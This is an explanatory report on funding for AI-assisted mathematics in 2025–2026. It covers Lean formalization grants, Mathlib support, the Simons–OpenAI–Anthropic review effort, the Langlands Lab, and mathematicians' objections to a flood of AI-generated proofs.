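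At EPFL in Lausanne, Maryna Viazovska, Viktor Kunčak and Antoine Bosselut want software to translate entire research papers into Lean. A whole paper is harder to translate than a single theorem because its notation and assumptions may be stated pages away from where they are used. The team starts from Lean blueprints, readable outlines that split a proof into lemmas and link each lemma to its Lean version. In EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025), Viazovska said the goal is to teach machines to "understand and communicate" fluently in the language of mathematics. Kunčak expects researchers and AI systems to "collaborate in verifying, and eventually discovering, new mathematical results".

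This project has a commercial competitor, Math Inc., which had formalized Viazovska's own sphere-packing work by April 2026. The grant is therefore hard to justify on the grounds that no company has an incentive to build such tools. The remaining argument for it is that EPFL has to give its tools away.

Anton Leykin of Georgia Tech is connecting Lean to Macaulay2, a computer algebra system, with colleagues at South Carolina, Warwick and Cornell. Macaulay2 is good at calculation but does not produce Lean proofs. Suppose a Lean user knows that x + y = 3 and xy = 1 and wants to prove that x² + y² = 7. An algebra system can find the identity

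x² + y² − 7 = (x + y + 3)(x + y − 3) − 2(xy − 1)

Both terms on the right are zero, because x + y − 3 = 0 and xy − 1 = 0, so the left side is zero too. To check the identity, Lean only has to multiply out the brackets. In real problems, which have many variables, finding such an identity can be very difficult, but checking it is still routine.

The interface would also let Macaulay2 users turn computer-assisted proofs into Lean with some help from AI. "This grant gives me a foothold in a new world," Leykin said in Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant*, calling it a chance to "move beyond the hype". Much of the work is conventional software engineering, as it is in the LMFDB project, and the eventual user could be a person or a machine.

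### Automated proof search

Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton are aiming for more autonomous AI. According to UCLA, they are developing a theory of automated proof discovery and accompanying search algorithms. The university describes automating discovery in research mathematics as the next challenge for AI.

Their first test is to find resolution proofs, which show that a set of yes-or-no conditions cannot all hold. Resolution uses a single rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". If repeated use of the rule leads to a contradiction, the conditions cannot all hold. Each step is trivial, but the number of possible sequences of steps can be enormous, which makes resolution a clean setting for studying search.

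The second test was to apply machine learning to Sidorenko's conjecture, which concerns a network G, in which a fraction p of all possible links are present, and a small pattern H with e links. If G were random, a random placement of H would fit into G with probability about p^e. The conjecture is that the probability is at least p^e for every such G if H is bipartite, meaning that its points divide into two sides with links only between the sides.

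When H is a path with two links, the proof takes one line. Suppose point i in G is linked to a fraction dᵢ of the points. The probability that H fits is the average of dᵢ², and p is the average of dᵢ. The average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the probability is at least p².

Mathematicians had proved many other cases, but *On Sidorenko exponents of hypergraphs* (2025) still described the conjecture as "widely open" in the month of the award. Two months later, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reported that the AI system AlphaEvolve had searched for a counterexample in the smallest unsettled case and found none.

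OpenAI then disproved the conjecture in 2026 with a counterexample that *Elementary Proofs of Commonality of the House Graph and $K_4$* (2026) cites. Meka and Kothari can still use the conjecture as a test, since it holds for many patterns and is unsettled for others, and their theory would be public, while a company can keep its methods private. But the fund had promised to support work that was unlikely to happen otherwise, and famous open problems were the ones AI companies most wanted to solve. By that standard, the money for definitions, databases and careful statements looks better spent.

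The paper that cites the counterexample is itself an example of AI as a collaborator. Its author credits ChatGPT-5.5 with inspiring the proofs and ChatGPT-6.1 with a shorter treatment of one step, and takes full responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

Other grantees also want to go beyond assistance. Jamie Vicary and Pietro Liò are designing new kinds of neural network for mathematics, which the University of Cambridge says may have advantages "beyond the current AI Copilot paradigm". Kalil had named a copilot as the fund's ultimate goal. The agent in Renaissance Philanthropy's *GNN-SMT* will explore possible proofs with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique that AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go. In *Win a prestigious award to build systems for powering AI4Math breakthroughs*, Mai (2025) invited students to join the Sketchpad team in "pushing AI to tackle high-impact mathematical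 problems".

### Gifts to Lean and Mathlib

Many of these projects depend on Lean and Mathlib, which need their own funding. In 2025 Alex Gerko gave them $10 million, separately from the fund. Half went to Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, to make Lean easier to use through ordinary language, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. The other half went to Mathlib and created the Mathlib Initiative, housed at Renaissance Philanthropy.

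Volunteers built Mathlib but could not keep up with its growth. The initiative hires professional reviewers and builds software to speed up reviewing. This directly affects the grantees, because Buzzard's team and the LMFDB team both need their definitions accepted into Mathlib. Lean users asked in 2024 who would maintain things when grants ran out, and the initiative partly answers that question for the shared library, but not for each grantee's tool.

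Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are also incubating a library in which AI writes all the formal mathematics. Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti* calls the library an experiment, with "human-directed and human-reviewed roadmaps". In this collaboration, people decide what the library should contain, and AI contributors write and maintain all the Lean code.

### The second round

XTX added $13.5 million in March 2026, bringing the fund to $31.5 million. The press release is dated 5 March 2025, but the year is wrong, since the release gives a deadline in 2026 and describes the first round as complete. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) set aside $10.5 million for new grants of $100,000 to $1 million and $3 million for micro-grants and other field building. At the first round's average, $10.5 million would pay for about 17 projects.

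The fund kept its open-access rule, which also requires grantees to put preprints in public repositories. Both ambitions remain. On its current page, Renaissance Philanthropy asks for "critical tools to empower mathematicians" and offers seed grants of up to $100,000 for purposes that include new approaches to automated theorem proving.

The fund also tried to bring in new people. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* (2026) offered seven students $20,000 to $30,000 each to spend ten weeks with a first-round team. One placement was with Buzzard's group, and another was on a project that turns undergraduate exercises into levels of a Lean game, with hints. The stipends would total at most $210,000, about a third of an average grant.

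Applications for the second round closed on 30 March 2026, and the fund planned to decide in August. A search in early December found no public list of winners.

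## 2026: Funders Respond as AI Systems Solve Major Open Problems

In April 2026 the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds academic AI research, gave $250,000 to a UCLA team for an AI that would pose mathematical questions as well as answer them. By the time Laude made its larger awards in October, OpenAI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and funders had begun paying mathematicians to check and understand what AI had produced.

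### An AI that asks its own questions

The computer scientist Amit Sahai leads the UCLA project, "Accelerating the Queen of Sciences". The five other members include Terence Tao, as well as Wei Wang and Raghu Meka, who already had funding for related work. Wang leads UCLA's DARPA contract, and Meka has a grant from the AI for Math Fund.

UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026) describes a system with an exploration mode, in which the model speculates freely about hidden patterns and open questions. A verification layer then evaluates these ideas, using formal proof systems to keep the results rigorous. The team also wants the model to work through entire textbooks, make up new problems and learn from its failed attempts.

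A classic example shows how the two parts could work together. For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime. An explorer might conjecture that the formula always gives a prime. It does so up to n = 39, but a verifier that kept going would reject the conjecture at n = 40, where the value is 1681 = 41². At n = 41 the value is 41 × 43, and 41 divides the value whenever n is a multiple of 41. Other polynomials behave similarly, which suggests a better conjecture, that no polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives only primes unless it is constant. This is true, and Lean could check a proof.

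Exploration is harder to test than verification. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the statement it proves is interesting, and most true statements are not. UCLA's description does not explain how the system would recognize a good question.

Sahai was most excited by the goal of "creating AI capable of wonder-based discovery in mathematics". Tao said that "a rigorously verified, effective and genuinely creative explorer of mathematical results" now seemed within reach. UCLA calls the system a "research partner", but an AI that picks its own questions is closer to an autonomous researcher than to a collaborator. The AI for Math Fund's call and DARPA's missing-lemma test both left the choice of question to people.

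Laude Institute chose eight teams, including UCLA, from 125 proposals (*Announcing Moonshots // ONE*, 2026). Each team had six months to produce a vision paper, a benchmark with a prize, an open-source proof of concept and a plan for a research lab costing $10 million or more (Laude Institute, *Moonshots*).

In October Laude picked four winners. A Cornell team building tools for public debate received its $10 million award on 29 October, according to *Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate* (2026). Edge Medicine (2026), a health-care project at UC San Francisco and UC Berkeley, also announced an award. A search in early December did not identify the other two winners, so it is unclear whether UCLA was one of them.

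Laude's funding includes $17.25 million of public money from the National Science Foundation, according to *Oh Laude-y!*, a critical blog post (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Bak-Coleman identified 13 academics on the selection committee who were likely to have applied for funding themselves, and found eight of them on teams that won money in the first round. The committee included Tom Kalil, whose organization runs the AI for Math Fund, but none of the six UCLA researchers.

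### Navier–Stokes, then the Riemann hypothesis

The university teams were still at an early stage when the companies published their results. OpenAI first released ten results on long-standing open problems. In September it announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts at once. The model had worked through about 4,000 problems to produce them, according to *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

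There are fewer solved problems than manuscripts. OpenAI groups the manuscripts into 372 families, and one family can include several related proofs or consequences of the same result, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) explains.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. A Lean version followed in early December and passed its checks in under 48 hours, according to headlines collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

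Company models had thus solved two of the three famous problems named in DARPA's solicitation within the first year of expMath's schedule. The third, P versus NP, was still open on 3 December. DARPA planned only evaluations in those subject areas, so these results do not mean that expMath failed. But its teams are building an AI co-author while companies already have systems that can do much harder mathematics than the missing-lemma test requires.

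The Riemann proof also raised the question of credit, which the 2024 call had left open. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, and the institute had not decided who should get the money. Tao predicted in 2024 that mathematicians would settle such matters through test cases, and the Riemann proof is a major one.

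Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said on a panel at MIT in November that mathematics had changed more "in the last two months than in the last 100 years". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said on the same panel, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding" (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*).

### Paying mathematicians to check and understand AI's proofs

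On 15 October the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians "navigate the rapid rise of artificial intelligence" in their field (Simons Foundation, 2026).

OpenAI is giving $5 million and will also provide models and computing power. Anthropic is also contributing $5 million, in a mix of money, computing and access to Claude, according to 凤凰网. That would leave $5 million for the foundation, although EconoTimes noted that the original announcements gave a figure only for OpenAI.

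Researchers submit proposals to the foundation, which runs the awards. The money will pay for workshops, conferences and other activities where mathematicians assess AI-assisted results, compare their experiences with the tools and develop standards for review. Grantees, who may include teams in other basic sciences, also get access to the companies' AI.

In the Simons effort, the AI may already have produced the proof, and the mathematician has to find out whether it is right, why it works and what else it is good for. This job is very different from the one in most of the AI for Math Fund's grants, where a mathematician typically has an idea or a finished proof and software helps to develop or check it.

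Even the first of these can be difficult. In one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, the proof used +1 for a quantity that should have been −1 under the paper's own conventions. The argument relied on a theorem that requires a certain count to be zero, but the count was zero only with the wrong sign. Two other manuscripts used the same construction. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after publication and revised 14 more.

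Lean would have rejected the claim that the count was zero. But only about 42% of the main results came with Lean material, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

A Lean proof shows much less about why a result is true than about whether it is true. The proof that √2 is irrational works because 2 divides n whenever it divides n². The other primes have this property too, as does 6, because it has no repeated prime factor. But 4 does not, since it divides 2² but not 2, and √4 is a whole number. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the theorem about √2 would not learn why the same argument works for 6 but fails for 4.

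Experts could take months to read a long AI proof this way. Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, said on the podcast *Odd Lots* that he gave up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages.

Tao has described a change from scarce proofs to abundant ones, with no guarantee that human checking and understanding will keep up. In late November, according to AIAIAI.FYI, he called the big companies' AI proofs "toxic waste" and faulted them for a lack of understanding. In 2024 he was relaxed about enormous proofs that no single person understands. The two positions are compatible because somebody understood each part of the older proofs, whereas it is possible that nobody understands a new AI proof.

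The partnership has an obvious conflict of interest, since two companies are helping to pay for the review of their own output and supplying some of the tools. Putting the foundation in charge of the awards is a sensible safeguard. The limited funding is a bigger concern. Even if mathematicians spent all $15 million on OpenAI's October release, they would have about $40,000 for each family of results, well under a year's pay for a postdoctoral researcher. The companies can also produce new proofs much faster than the foundation can organize workshops.

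The foundation has started to support institutions as well. On 19 October it opened a call for grants to institutes that combine mathematics and AI, with applications due on 1 December (Simons Foundation, *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes*, 2026).

### The Langlands Lab

XTX Markets, which pays for the AI for Math Fund, made its own £5 million grant on 27 October for a laboratory at Imperial College London. Kevin Buzzard will lead the laboratory. His team was already using a grant from the fund to translate recent theorems into Lean.

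The Langlands Lab takes its name from the Langlands program, a huge web of results and conjectures that connects number theory with analysis. One of its simplest cases involves the equation

y² + y = x³ − x²

For a prime p, count the pairs (x, y) of remainders modulo p that satisfy the equation, and subtract that count from p. There are four solutions for each of p = 2, 3 and 5, so the answers are −2, −1 and 1. Now multiply out the infinite product

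q(1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)² ⋯ × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)² ⋯ = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + ⋯

The coefficients of q², q³ and q⁵ are also −2, −1 and 1, and the match continues for every prime. The product is a modular form, so this is the kind of match Wiles needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The Langlands program predicts much more general connections, most of them far harder to state.

According to Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026), the lab aims to produce new results verified in Lean and papers that make them accessible to other mathematicians. It plans free interactive tools that people could use to work through difficult ideas and proofs. The university also expects the lab to explore how AI could change doctoral training.

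The papers and interactive tools matter as much as the theorems. The AI for Math Fund's 2024 call did not require readable proofs, but here the same donor is paying for both the proof and the explanation. The Langlands program is a good test because its papers are notoriously hard to read, even when people write them. It is also risky because Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that Buzzard's group will need.

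### Platforms from Caltech and Google

Caltech and the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) announced on 7 October that they are building an AI platform "with mathematicians, for mathematicians". Caltech (2026) says the platform is meant to help people organize, synthesize and carry out mathematical work without losing track of the more human side of the process. It is clearly intended as a collaborator. It is not clear who is paying for it.

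Google's AI for Math Initiative is older, having launched in October 2025, and its funding is clearer. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, supplies money, and Google DeepMind supplies access to systems such as AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve. The partners are Imperial College London, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the IHES near Paris, the Simons Institute at UC Berkeley and the Tata Institute in India. They are supposed to identify problems suited to AI as well as use the tools, so mathematicians have a say in which problems are studied. Unlike in the Simons effort, the company that makes the AI also runs the program.

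### Did mathematicians ask for this?

The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work", as quoted in Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026). The Swedish article *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* (Stenlund, 2026) also presented the pledge as an attempt to placate angry mathematicians after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

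The objection is only partly right. Mathematicians had asked for solutions to Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and the Clay Institute had offered $1 million for each, but nobody had asked for 722 manuscripts on one day, with Lean material for fewer than half of the main results. Checking them takes time that people had planned to spend on other things. A grant can help pay for that work, but it doesn't make the work more welcome.

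The funders made their case in the announcements, before the objection appeared in the press. OpenAI hoped to turn AI's advances into deeper human understanding and new discoveries. Anthropic acknowledged that using AI well in mathematics takes time, effort and resources. In doing so, it conceded that the companies' progress has created burdens for other people, but it didn't answer the complaint that mathematicians had no say in this.

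Many mathematicians were already uneasy by June, when hundreds of them signed the Leiden Declaration. It warned that AI can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs, which puts reviewers under growing pressure. It said that students and early-career mathematicians often suffer most. Buzzard supported the declaration and called the tech companies' sudden interest in mathematics "quite striking", according to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*, a repost of an Ars Technica article.

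In August a group of students at Caltech asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits for a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours. Anthropic agreed, and OpenAI matched the amount. Quanta Magazine, which the Simons Foundation supports, reported in October that an open letter against the event had since attracted several thousand signatures. The signatories feared a flood of bad mathematics and thought that AI companies would take credit for the work of talented undergraduates.

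Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, got the two sides talking. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organizers agreed to part ways. A nonprofit led by Tao and XTX Markets provided funding and practical help. At the suggestion of Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, the organizers changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results. Some of the teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their work with mentors. The new event was planned for mid-November.

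One candidate is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof of the odd order theorem, a landmark in the study of symmetry. The proof runs to more than 250 pages and fills a whole 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. A team led by Georges Gonthier finished checking it in Coq in 2012, so nobody seriously doubts that it is correct. Mathematicians would still like a proof they could read in an afternoon, and an AI that helped a student find one would be doing something nearly everyone in the dispute wanted.

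The mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22–23 October took a similar position on a larger scale, calling for partnerships that would include companies as well as government agencies. Mathematicians would guide the work, which would center on people, especially trainees. They also wanted to preserve ways to contribute to mathematics without using AI, which partly addresses the Association's concerns.

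The Langlands Lab does well by the Harvard standard because a mathematician runs it and chose its subject. The Simons effort does fairly well because mathematicians propose the activities and a foundation that knows the field selects them. But neither gives mathematicians control over what OpenAI or Anthropic releases next.

The summit's most useful advice may be about careers. Harvard CMSA recommends that the profession stop placing primary value on being first to prove a result, particularly when AI tools could supply the argument with little effort. It wants hiring and promotion committees to give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also says that authors remain responsible for understanding their papers and that "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility". In 2024, Lean users complained that hiring committees did not value software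 maintenance. If committees treat explaining AI proofs the same way, young mathematicians will have good reason to avoid that work, whatever the Simons Foundation funds.
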